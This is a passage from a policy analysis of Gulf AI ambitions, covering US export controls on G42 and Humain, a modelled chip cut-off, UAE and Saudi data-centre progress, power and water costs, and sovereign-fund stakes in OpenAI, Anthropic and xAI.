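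G42 has since agreed to go further. In February 2026 Helberg told a congressional hearing that the company would build a "common operating picture", which TNW describes as a system that would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's UAE clusters in breach of export rules. Helberg called it "unprecedented" and said it might spread to the other members of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. Much depends on whether officials will see customers' names and records of what they run, or only a summary that G42 prepares. Helberg's description leaves this open.

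Microsoft had already obtained a private version of this in 2024. Its investment agreement gave it audit rights over how G42 used its technology.

Monitoring is useful to Washington when combined with licensing, though it does not itself stop anyone from using a chip. G42 knows that an official who can see a forbidden customer on a cluster can threaten to withhold the next shipment because of that customer.

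Sources disagree about whether the monitoring continued after July. Just Security argues that the old limits on Chinese customers were conditions of export licences, so they lapsed once G42 no longer needed licences, and the American government lost visibility and legal authority. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, took the opposite view in an interview with an Abu Dhabi newspaper. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports his argument that the upgrade makes AI more secure and that some of the commentary was "inaccurate".

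Just Security had the better legal argument that summer, since the published rule doesn't require G42 to build a common operating picture. But G42 has a strong practical reason to build one anyway. If it has not become an American company by April, it will be asking BIS for a favour, and BIS weighs an applicant's compliance record. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

### Who uses the chips

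The May 2025 framework envisaged up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year for the UAE. G42 would reportedly get 100,000 of them, and the rest would go to American companies with data centres in the country. That would still make G42 a large buyer by the standards of almost any country, but if deliveries followed that split, American companies would manage four fifths of the chips.

Stargate UAE follows the same pattern. G42 is building the site, Nvidia supplies the chips, and the partners announced in May 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. G42 is therefore roughly the developer and landlord, while American companies decide what the computers do. Even the chips licensed to G42 may serve American tenants. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would go towards bringing Stargate's first 200 megawatts online.

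The Gulf owner of a leased data centre still has some power. It can favour one tenant over another, negotiate for a block of computing time, and learn how to run a very large site. To train a model on the whole cluster, though, it has to persuade the operators to free up the capacity.

G42 had considerable legal freedom to pick customers for the fifth that it manages itself for about four months. The Bureau of Industry and Security ended that in November with the rule announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

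The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, puts it at 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, scores about 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. Far fewer of the newest chips would reach it. BIS adds together sites that work as a single system, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across connected buildings. The control also applies if an operator takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

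All this applies to G42 despite its approved status. Under the July rule, approval does not override the end-use controls in part 744 of the export regulations, where BIS placed the remote-access control. The gap that Just Security found in August has therefore mostly closed. G42 can still rent to an Emirati bank or an Indian software company without US permission. It cannot supply a large Chinese AI company and expect more chips unless somebody obtains a licence, which makes it difficult for Abu Dhabi to serve both sides of the technology race from the same hardware.

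BIS put the rule into force on the day of publication and invited comments afterwards. An operator planning a data centre over five or ten years has to allow for its list of permitted customers changing within a week.

### If Washington stopped supplying chips

Washington has refused the Gulf advanced chips before. In late 2023 the Biden administration extended its export controls, effectively barring Nvidia's best chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that this halted or delayed flagship projects, and that Chinese companies moved in with AI platforms that carried few restrictions on use. The episode is only a partial guide to what would happen if Washington refused again now, because neither state had much advanced hardware to lose in 2023.

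A US cut-off today would probably leave the installed chips running, because Nvidia's processors do not need regular authorisation from the Commerce Department to operate. When the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries in May 2026, it told bona fide data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their existing chips "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) observes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or give a timetable. The precedent is reassuring about installed chips, but BIS kept the option of going further.

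Suppose it did go further, and replacements, manufacturer's support and new generations of chips all stopped on the same day. The operator's computing power would stay level while the rest of the world's grew. If the operator starts with a share s₀ of world capacity, and world capacity multiplies by g each year, its share after t years is

s(t) = s₀ / gᵗ

If g is 2.5, close to the recent yearly growth in sales of AI computing power, the operator keeps 40% of its original share after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. An operator that began with 2% of the world's capacity would have 0.32% two years later.

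The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Capacity means computing power. A count of chips would hide the improvement from one generation to the next.
- World capacity grows at a steady 2.5-fold a year. At twofold growth the operator would keep 25% of its share after two years, and at 3.5-fold only 8%.
- No chips fail. If 5% of them broke each year and the operator could not replace them, the two-year figure would drop from 16% to about 14%.
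- The operator finds no other supply, whether through smugglers, Chinese manufacturers or rented capacity abroad.

Stockpiling chips gives an operator only limited protection against a cut-off. An operator that doubled its holdings just before one would be back at its original share after about nine months. G42 can buy freely until April, and a rush of orders before then would delay the effect of a cut-off, provided that it had data centres with enough space and power to run the chips.

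The data centres can remain useful even as the Gulf's share falls. A ministry could keep running its Arabic assistant and might even improve it, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware and the operator could download better open-weight models. But training frontier models requires keeping pace with the largest clusters. After two years, a frozen Gulf operator would probably have a decent national AI service but no prospect of becoming a pole.

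A lapse of G42's approval in April 2027 would be a milder event. OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and the others would keep importing chips into the UAE, so the country's total computing power could keep growing at full speed and international rankings would show no setback. However, the part under Emirati management would stop growing unless BIS granted G42 individual licences.

### Leverage in the other direction

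One counterargument is that cutting off the Gulf would also hurt American companies. A company that has put billions of dollars into an Abu Dhabi data centre cannot move it, and the Emirati state controls the land, the power lines and the police. On this view, each new American data centre in the Gulf makes a cut-off less likely. Some of the people most convinced that the Gulf has leverage are Americans who oppose the deals. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, warned that the United States had escaped its dependence on the region's oil and should not repeat it with AI. Just Security similarly expects the July rule to increase Emirati influence over American AI policy.

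The reply has some merit, but a complete break would hurt the Gulf states more than the American companies. Soliman forecasts that the six Gulf states will get 5–10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. If American companies ran four fifths of those, as planned in the UAE, a break would deprive them of 4–8% of new chips worldwide. That would be painful and expensive, but they would recover. The Gulf states would lose almost their entire supply of new advanced chips. Seizing the American servers would help them only for a while, because the chips would age.

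Just Security reported in August 2026 that Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March because of Iranian attacks. Amazon's global cloud business kept running despite the outage. But those sites were much smaller than the planned campus, and a company that did a large part of its model training in Abu Dhabi would find an interruption harder to absorb.

American AI models stored in the UAE may be the host's best source of leverage, but they seem more a reason for American caution than something Abu Dhabi could use. The July rule makes it easier for American companies to keep frontier models in the country, and Just Security raises the concern that the models' parameters will be harder to protect from theft there. A government that obtained a copy could keep it after the Americans left, but it would still need chips to run the model, and it would have ruined its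 relations with Washington.

Sunk investment probably protects the Gulf mainly through lobbying. American companies with money in Abu Dhabi would urge the White House not to impose a cut-off long before one took effect, which makes a sudden, total refusal unlikely. Their lobbying gives less protection against slow licences, awkward conditions or an approval that expires every nine months, and delay has been Washington's usual method with the Gulf so far.

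### Nvidia after Huang, and the bills in Congress

Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO's resignation mean for the Middle East's AI buildout?* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 and that the board made the finance chief, Colette Kress, interim leader. His departure would deprive the Gulf's rulers of a supplier President Trump listened to.

Soliman and Winter-Levy both told Hancock that they expect the existing deals to survive. Winter-Levy added that a successor will struggle to replace Huang's personal ties to Gulf leaders quickly. Winter-Levy also predicts that Nvidia will become stricter about how customers use its chips. If it does, Gulf buyers will face closer questioning from Nvidia as well as from the US government.

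Soliman is right that the contracts rest on government agreements, but the governments' terms are changing too. BIS released the remote-access rule three days after Huang resigned. The scandal cannot be the whole explanation, because parts of the rule had been expected for some time. Morrison Foerster does, however, mention worldwide attention to chips reaching China as part of the background.

Congress also wants a larger role. After the resignation, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called on Congress to pass three chip-control bills: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the annual defence bill. All three bills were still proposals in mid-November.

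The AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries, much as it does with arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Lawfare describes the fight over the bill as partly a contest between Congress and the president for control of export policy. The bill would have little direct effect on the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which are not adversaries, but if Congress won the right to review some chip sales, it might later ask to review others.

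The Chip Security Act would affect the Gulf sooner. It would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location, so American officials could check where Humain's hardware was without relying on Humain's reports.

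## How much computing power is running, and the electricity behind it

The UAE and Saudi Arabia plan more than 11 gigawatts of AI data centres between them. By early December 2026, the Emirati developers had finished, or nearly finished, buildings for about 300 megawatts, and no one had confirmed that any of the big new projects in either country was running.

A data centre goes through four stages, which headlines often conflate. A company announces it, contractors build it, engineers complete and test it, and customers start using its chips. In the testing stage, called commissioning, engineers run the power and cooling systems under load. A completed building may contain few or no chips.

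The most advanced large project is Stargate UAE. On 8 December 2026 Khazna, G42's data centre company, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is entering commissioning and that contractors are mobilising for the next phase. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* had put the site's running capacity at zero. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, expected both buildings to be operating in December.

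Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate. The project is late, as its original target was about the third quarter of 2025, according to Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*. MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) reports that a company called Centix Global AI has just signed a framework agreement for that campus.

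| Project | Size | Stage in early December 2026 | Expected to run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US campus, all phases | 5 GW | Announced May 2025; first gigawatt begun | No date for the full campus | Alexander |
| Stargate UAE, within the campus | 1 GW | Under construction since June 2025 | About January 2028 | Epoch AI |
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 MW | Buildings complete, entering commissioning | December 2026 | Telecompaper, Epoch AI |
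| Khazna's Ajman site | 100 MW | Close to delivery | December 2026 | Nagraj, Blackridge Research |
| Microsoft-G42 expansion | 200 MW | Announced November 2025 | – | Blackridge Research |
| Centix campus, Al-Ain | 200 MW | Framework agreement signed | – | MEED |
| Humain, overall target | Over 6 GW | Announced May 2025 | Mid-2030s | Alexander |
| Humain, first tranche | 250 MW | Financed January 2026 | – | Alexander |
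| Humain-Nvidia programme | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | Announced October 2026 | In phases from late 2026 | Hancock |
| Humain-xAI data centre | 500 MW | Announced November 2025 | – | Hancock |

Several rows overlap, so adding up the column would count some megawatts two or three times. For example, Humain's partnerships count towards its overall target.

The date for the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE looks optimistic. Epoch assumed that work on eight more 100-megawatt buildings would start from about December 2025 and that each would take a year and a half. If contractors are only now mobilising for those buildings, at that pace they would finish in mid-2028 at the earliest, and later if they stagger the work. Some buildings may have been started during 2026, but Epoch's latest detailed image of the site is from November 2025.

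The remaining 4 gigawatts are much less certain. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the government will probably spread them across several locations.

It is harder to tell how much Humain has built in Saudi Arabia. The company says its plan for more than 6 gigawatts is on schedule despite the war with Iran, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The original target was 6.6 gigawatts within a decade, or an average of 660 megawatts a year. The Nvidia programme, Humain's most specific commitment so far, would provide 84.

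Alexander cites an industry count of about 1 gigawatt of data centres installed or under construction across the Gulf at the end of 2024, with roughly 40% in each of the two countries. Most of it was for ordinary cloud computing, such as websites and company databases.

### From chips to megawatts

Export approvals are given in chips and construction plans in megawatts, so comparing them requires a figure for the power each chip needs. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025. That is about 2 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the server and network equipment. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 2.5 million chips for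 the full 5-gigawatt campus, which is also 2 kilowatts a chip.

Humain's programme with Nvidia comes to 3.1 kilowatts a chip. The difference might come from cooling, chips that draw more power, or spare capacity, since 84 megawatts is a maximum. This section uses both figures.

| | At 2 kW a chip | At 3.1 kW a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to fill 200 MW | 100,000 | about 65,000 |
| Power used by 35,000 chips | 70 MW | about 109 MW |
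| Share of 200 MW that 35,000 chips would fill | 35% | about 54% |
| Chips needed to fill 5 GW | 2.5 million | 1.6 million |

The 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill between a third and just over half of Stargate UAE's first phase. The July 2026 rule has lifted that limit for now.

The limit is more serious for the whole campus. At 2 kilowatts each, the 500,000 chips a year envisaged in May 2025 would use about 1 gigawatt of new capacity annually, so the 5-gigawatt campus would take five years to fill even if Nvidia delivered every chip. Humain's 35,000 chips would use less than 2% of its target capacity.

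Measuring capacity in megawatts also leaves out improvements in the chips. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work. It expects 253,000 of them from the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE and about 2.02 million from the full gigawatt. The last 800 megawatts would thus provide about 75% more computing power per megawatt than the first 200, since they would get newer chips. Better hardware would therefore partly offset a delay, though competitors can buy the same hardware.

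### Compared with the largest sites

In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and has an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. By November it was second to a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. Stargate UAE's first phase would have about a fifth of the power of Colossus 2. Epoch says about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size could reverse the order of the top two, but it could not account for the fivefold difference between Colossus 2 and Stargate UAE's first phase.

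The first phase in Abu Dhabi would have three times the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with only slightly more electricity, because it would use American chips. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put the Horinger site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The leading American sites are growing too. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, and lists four other American sites on course for more than 1,500 megawatts by the end of that year. A completed Stargate UAE would be less than half the size of Fairwater. Developers could still train very capable models there, but they would train the largest ones elsewhere unless the operators linked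 the site to others.

#### The Gulf's share of world compute

The available estimates give only an upper limit on the Gulf's share of computing power. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based partly on Epoch's data, puts the United States at 75% of the world's frontier AI compute, China at 15%, the European Union at under 5% and all other countries together at 5%. That last 5% includes Japan, India, South Korea and Canada as well as the Gulf.

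A rough calculation suggests a much lower number. Alexander cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States had about 15 gigawatts of AI compute at the start of 2026, three quarters of the world total. That puts the world total at about 20 gigawatts, of which 200 megawatts is 1%. Alexander also cites other estimates of the world total, from 15 to 44 gigawatts, which would put the share between 0.5% and 1.3%. The world total has also grown since.

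The same group expects the United States to have 50 gigawatts by 2028. If the US share is still three quarters of the world total, the world will have about 67 gigawatts, and a finished Stargate UAE would account for 1.5% of it. All 5 gigawatts of the campus would be about 7.5%, but nobody expects the whole campus to be finished by then.

Longer-range forecasts allow for a larger Gulf share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts all countries outside the United States, China and Europe at about 11% of world compute by the end of the decade. If the Gulf took half of that, it would have 5–6%, near the bottom of the 5–10% of new chips that Soliman forecast for the Middle East Institute. Half is generous, since India, South Korea and Canada also have gigawatt plans. North America accounts for 80% of the planned power in the giant data centre proposals of 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's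 *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), which leaves 20% for the Gulf and the rest of the world.

### What cheap electricity is worth

The Gulf has some of the cheapest energy in the world, which supporters of its plans usually cite first. In October 2025 Saudi Arabia awarded a solar project at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour and a wind project at 1.3 cents, a world-record low for wind. That month the Emirati company Masdar began building a 5.2-gigawatt solar plant with a 19-gigawatt-hour battery, due in 2027. Alexander reports that Masdar had intended the plant to make hydrogen for export, but that it will now mainly supply data centres. If the panels average a quarter of their rated output, they will produce about 1.3 gigawatts averaged over day and night, and the battery could carry a 1-gigawatt load for 19 hours.

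How much is this worth to a company choosing a site? A load of 1 gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. If Gulf electricity costs 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour than American electricity, the operator saves

8.76 billion kWh × $0.03 ≈ $263 million a year.

Stargate UAE costs about $30 billion to build, according to The Straits Times, so the annual saving is 0.9% of the construction cost. At Epoch's higher estimate of $37.9 billion, it is 0.7%.

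Chips affect a data centre's costs far more than electricity does. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America finding that computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's upfront cost, and they assume it lasts four years. A $30 billion site would therefore write off about $6 billion of equipment a year, more than twenty times the saving from cheaper electricity. Even free electricity would save only about $660 million a year, at their estimated US price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

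Heat reduces the saving further. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity a site uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other losses add 20% to the equipment's use. Alexander gives an average PUE of about 1.8 in the Gulf, compared with 1.54 worldwide. By default, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators.

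| Site with 1 GW of IT power | PUE | Price per kWh | Electricity bill per year | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.2 | 7.5 cents | $788 million | – |
| Gulf, modern building | 1.4 | 4.5 cents | $552 million | $236 million |
| Gulf, regional average | 1.8 | 4.5 cents | $710 million | $79 million |

New liquid-cooled buildings should be much more energy-efficient than the regional average, which includes older sites. Still, an operator who built badly could lose most of the price advantage to air conditioning.

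### Whether speed matters more than price

Companies may care more about how soon they can get electricity than about its price. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay reduces that value by $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million. If the loss scales with size, a year's delay would cost a 1-gigawatt site $5.4 billion, or about twenty years' worth of the three-cent saving.

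Delay is expensive because running chips bring in so much revenue. At the model's rental prices, a full 1-gigawatt site would earn nearly $2 billion a month, so the yearly saving on electricity equals about four days of revenue. Those prices may not last, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, but the gap between revenue and the electricity saving would remain even if the estimates were considerably off.

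The UAE ranks first for speed among the ten countries in the model. A typical project there takes 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, and a data centre in the UAE is worth 3.5% more than an American one. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had argued in 2025 against moving American AI to the Gulf, so they had no obvious reason to favour the region in their model.

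The UAE's two-month lead is small and doesn't account for the war. With a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, the UAE falls slightly behind the United States. A prolonged war that caused a one-year delay would put it sixth. The model also relies partly on announced timelines, and the UAE's actual record is weaker than the model suggests. At Stargate UAE, builders took about 18 months to go from clearing land to finishing the buildings, while OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts running at Abilene within 13 months. The Ajman project is more than a year late.

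Customers matter even more than speed. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a data centre's value by about 8.5%. By the same ratio, losing just over 2% of revenue would cancel the UAE's advantage as a location. American limits on whom a Gulf operator may serve could easily reduce revenue by that much, at least for capacity without a long lease to a large American company.

#### The votes against American data centres

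The Gulf's lead could grow if the United States slows down. Alexander points out that Gulf governments face no public opposition to data centres, partly because they subsidise household electricity and partly because political protest is rare. Americans were already blocking or delaying dozens of projects worth tens of billions of dollars before the midterm elections. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that data centres might raise US electricity prices by 8% nationally and by as much as 25% in areas with the most data centres.

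On 3 November 2026, American voters voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

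These votes probably help the Gulf only a little, because each applies to one locality, and a developer turned away by one town can try another, or a friendlier state such as Texas. The largest proposals also include their own off-grid power plants, which at least avoids the wait for a grid connection. But if a nationwide slowdown delayed American projects by a year, the United States would fall to fifth in the Carnegie ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Companies could then choose Finland, Canada or India over the UAE, and all three are farther from Iranian missiles.

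### Gas, heat and water

The full 5-gigawatt campus would strain even the UAE's power system. It could use as much electricity as a quarter of current national demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Running continuously, it would use 43.8 terawatt-hours a year, so the comparison implies that the country now uses about 175 terawatt-hours. If the 5 gigawatts cover only IT equipment, cooling and electrical losses would raise the share to 30–35%, assuming a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 to 1.4.

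For comparison, the UAE's nuclear plant at Barakah has a capacity of 5.6 gigawatts, and nuclear power supplies 22.9% of the country's electricity, according to Syed and colleagues. The campus would need roughly a second Barakah, or about four solar plants like Masdar's. Masdar is building its plant in about two years, so solar is the more realistic choice for this decade.

Gas supplies 68.3% of the electricity and is the easy way to fill any gap. Running the whole campus on gas, at 55% efficiency, would burn about 8 billion cubic metres a year, which the UAE could not then export or use elsewhere. Gulf governments have traditionally sold gas to power producers well below the market price, so the electricity is cheap partly because it is subsidised. If the gas could sell for $10 per million British thermal units abroad, the fuel alone would be worth about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity,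 more than the whole price of 4.5 cents assumed above. The state would then be subsidising American companies to come, which it might still think worthwhile.

Power is hardest to supply in summer, when temperatures at the Abu Dhabi site can reach 50°C. A data centre needs the most cooling on the same afternoons when homes and offices use the most air conditioning. It also runs all year, so it can't rely on power that is spare only in winter, and a yearly surplus overstates what the grid can offer. The extra cost of cooling is a smaller problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate it at $60 million over the life of a 100-megawatt site, about a ninth of what a year's delay would cost.

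Water use depends mostly on the cooling method. Evaporative systems use 1.8 to 3 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. At that rate, the full campus would need 79 to 131 billion litres a year. The upper figure equals the use of about 720,000 residents, at the national average of about 500 litres a day each. Syed and colleagues cite a water stress score of 4.82 out of 5 for the UAE and note that desalination provides 42% of its drinking water. They warn of a feedback loop in which data centres need more desalinated water and desalination needs more energy.

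Desalination would probably add little to the campus's electricity use. Modern reverse-osmosis plants use roughly 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so desalinating 131 billion litres would take about half a terawatt-hour, or 1% of the campus's consumption. Older plants that boil seawater use several times more.

Immersion cooling, which submerges servers in a liquid that does not conduct electricity, cuts water use by 98.3% in Syed and colleagues' model. The Ajman site will use liquid cooling, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*, while Epoch lists Stargate UAE's cooling method as unknown. Liquid only carries the heat away from the chips, though, and the building still has to release it into the desert air. Doing that without evaporating water takes more electricity on hot days, which adds to the load on the grid in August.

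## What Gulf money buys

Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are paying for data centres at home and buying shares in the leading American AI companies. The shares have gained a lot of value, especially Abu Dhabi's, but they give their owners almost no say over how those companies build or use their models.

### The funds and what they own

Saudi Arabia's PIF managed $906 billion at the end of 2025, according to Tim Callen's *Evaluating the PIF’s Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction*, published by AGSI. It can spend only a fraction of that on AI, because about $320 billion is in Aramco shares that came from the government and much of the rest is in Saudi companies and property. *كيف توزعت استثمارات PIF السعودي بنهاية 2025؟*, in the newspaper Al Eqtisadiah, puts the fund's foreign investments at 663 billion riyals ($177 billion).

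Abu Dhabi spreads its wealth over several funds. Mubadala has $385 billion, according to TNW. MGX is much smaller but specialises in AI. Its first fund closed in mid-2026 with $49 billion. MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Bu's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. Some of the money comes from foreign pension funds, which is new for Abu Dhabi (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). Those investors expect a return, so MGX has less freedom than a purely state-funded investor to use its holdings for diplomacy.

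MGX is the Gulf's most prominent shareholder in the leading AI companies. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese) describes its main holdings, and *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (Ya Libnan, 2026) dates the funding rounds. The companies' own announcements disclose the Qatari holdings and Humain's stake in xAI. *Saudi Arabia’s $1trn wealth pot suffers an identity crisis* (2026) reports PIF's stake in SpaceX, which merged with xAI in 2026.

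| Investor | Holding | Date | Size | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026, after several earlier rounds | Co-led a $122 billion round | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board |
| MGX | Anthropic | February, May and November 2026 | Unrealised gain of about $20 billion | The founders and a trust |
| MGX | xAI, now part of SpaceX | January 2026 | Joined a $20 billion round | Elon Musk |
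| MGX | Aligned Data Centers | Acquisition complete by November 2026 | Co-owner; a further $5 billion committed with partners | MGX and its partners |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025 | Joined a $13 billion round | The founders and a trust |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI, now part of SpaceX | January 2026 | Joined the $20 billion round | Elon Musk |
| Humain | xAI, since converted into SpaceX shares | Early 2026 | $3 billion | Elon Musk |
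| PIF | SpaceX | 2026 | Part of roughly $90 billion in three American companies | Elon Musk |

The other two companies in PIF's $90 billion are the video game maker Electronic Arts and the film studio Paramount, so most of this money has little to do with AI. Qatar is also planning data centres. Its national AI company, Qai, has announced a $20 billion infrastructure partnership with the Canadian investor Brookfield (Blake, 2026, *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN*).

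### What a shareholder can decide

Anthropic's voting rules, which it had to publish before listing on the stock market in November 2026, show how little control a large investment can bring. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven and the general vote decides the other three. The founders can therefore fill those three seats even if every other shareholder opposes them.

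MGX's $20 billion gain allows a rough estimate of its stake in Anthropic. The Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. The stake must be worth at least as much as the gain, so it would be at least 1.1% of the company. If MGX had bought all its shares in the May round, at a $965 billion valuation, it would own nearly 3%. Shares bought in the listing could raise the figure a little.

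Suppose MGX owns 2% of Anthropic in ordinary voting shares. Amazon and Google together hold 28% in non-voting shares, so MGX would cast about 2.8% of the general vote. Amazon would cast none, though its stake is several times larger.

A shareholder of this size gets returns, financial information and meetings with executives. It has no right to the models' weights (their trained parameters) and cannot demand a version of a model for its own government. MGX could sell its shares in protest, but somebody else would buy them.

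### What a data centre or a laboratory brings

Building a data centre gives a Gulf state more control than buying shares does, though how much depends on the contract. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares four Gulf deals, two of which involve Humain. Amazon runs the cloud software in the $5 billion "AI Zone" it shares with Humain. Humain was expected to own and operate everything in its data centres with Nvidia, and Saudi officials described the first 18,000 chips as a national asset for training Saudi models. The Nvidia deal is much closer to what an independent pole would need, although Humain still needs American licences for the chips.

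Chavez calls the result "hybrid sovereignty", in which the Gulf state pays for and hosts the site while American firms keep control of important parts of it. Stargate UAE is a good example.

A laboratory costs far less than a gigawatt campus. It gives the country people who know how to train models, and export rules cannot take that knowledge away, although the researchers may leave for better jobs. A laboratory also needs chips, so a state that funds research but leases all its best hardware to foreign tenants may lack the computing power for its researchers' largest experiments.

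### The $1.4 trillion pledge

The UAE promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is 40% of the combined sovereign wealth of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, by Zalayat's figures. It averages $140 billion a year, fourteen times what MGX plans to invest. The total probably includes borrowed money, purchases of American goods and investments that Emirati companies would have made anyway. Even so, the UAE's foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule.

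In the AI framework of May 2025, the UAE also made a more specific commitment to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If Stargate UAE's cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt is typical, the full 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $150 billion, and matching it in the United States would cost the same again. Abu Dhabi can share both costs with partners and will own valuable assets in America. But it must help add at least a gigawatt in the United States for every gigawatt it adds at home, so building under this agreement cannot reduce the American lead in capacity.

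This money may give the Gulf states leverage, or it may only be what they have to pay for access. The timing of the first chip approvals is evidence for leverage. Soliman noted that the UAE's approval came after it confirmed matching investments. In November 2025, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told President Trump that Saudi Arabia would raise its pledge to almost $1 trillion, and the Commerce Department cleared chips for Humain a day later. AI companies also raise more money every few months, which gives them a reason to keep a large investor happy.

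The strongest example of Gulf money with conditions attached is a venture capital fund that Humain plans to launch with at least $10 billion. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said the fund will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centres or employing people in the kingdom. Hancock quotes him as saying, "We don't do passive investments." Young companies with few other backers might accept such terms, but the leading laboratories have less need to.

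Those laboratories have plenty of other investors. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Ya Libnan, so MGX's entire $49 billion fund equals about 12% of that total. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public and expects to net another $117 billion from its share sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Gulf funds would have more influence in a slump, when a patient state fund would stay invested while other investors wanted their money back.

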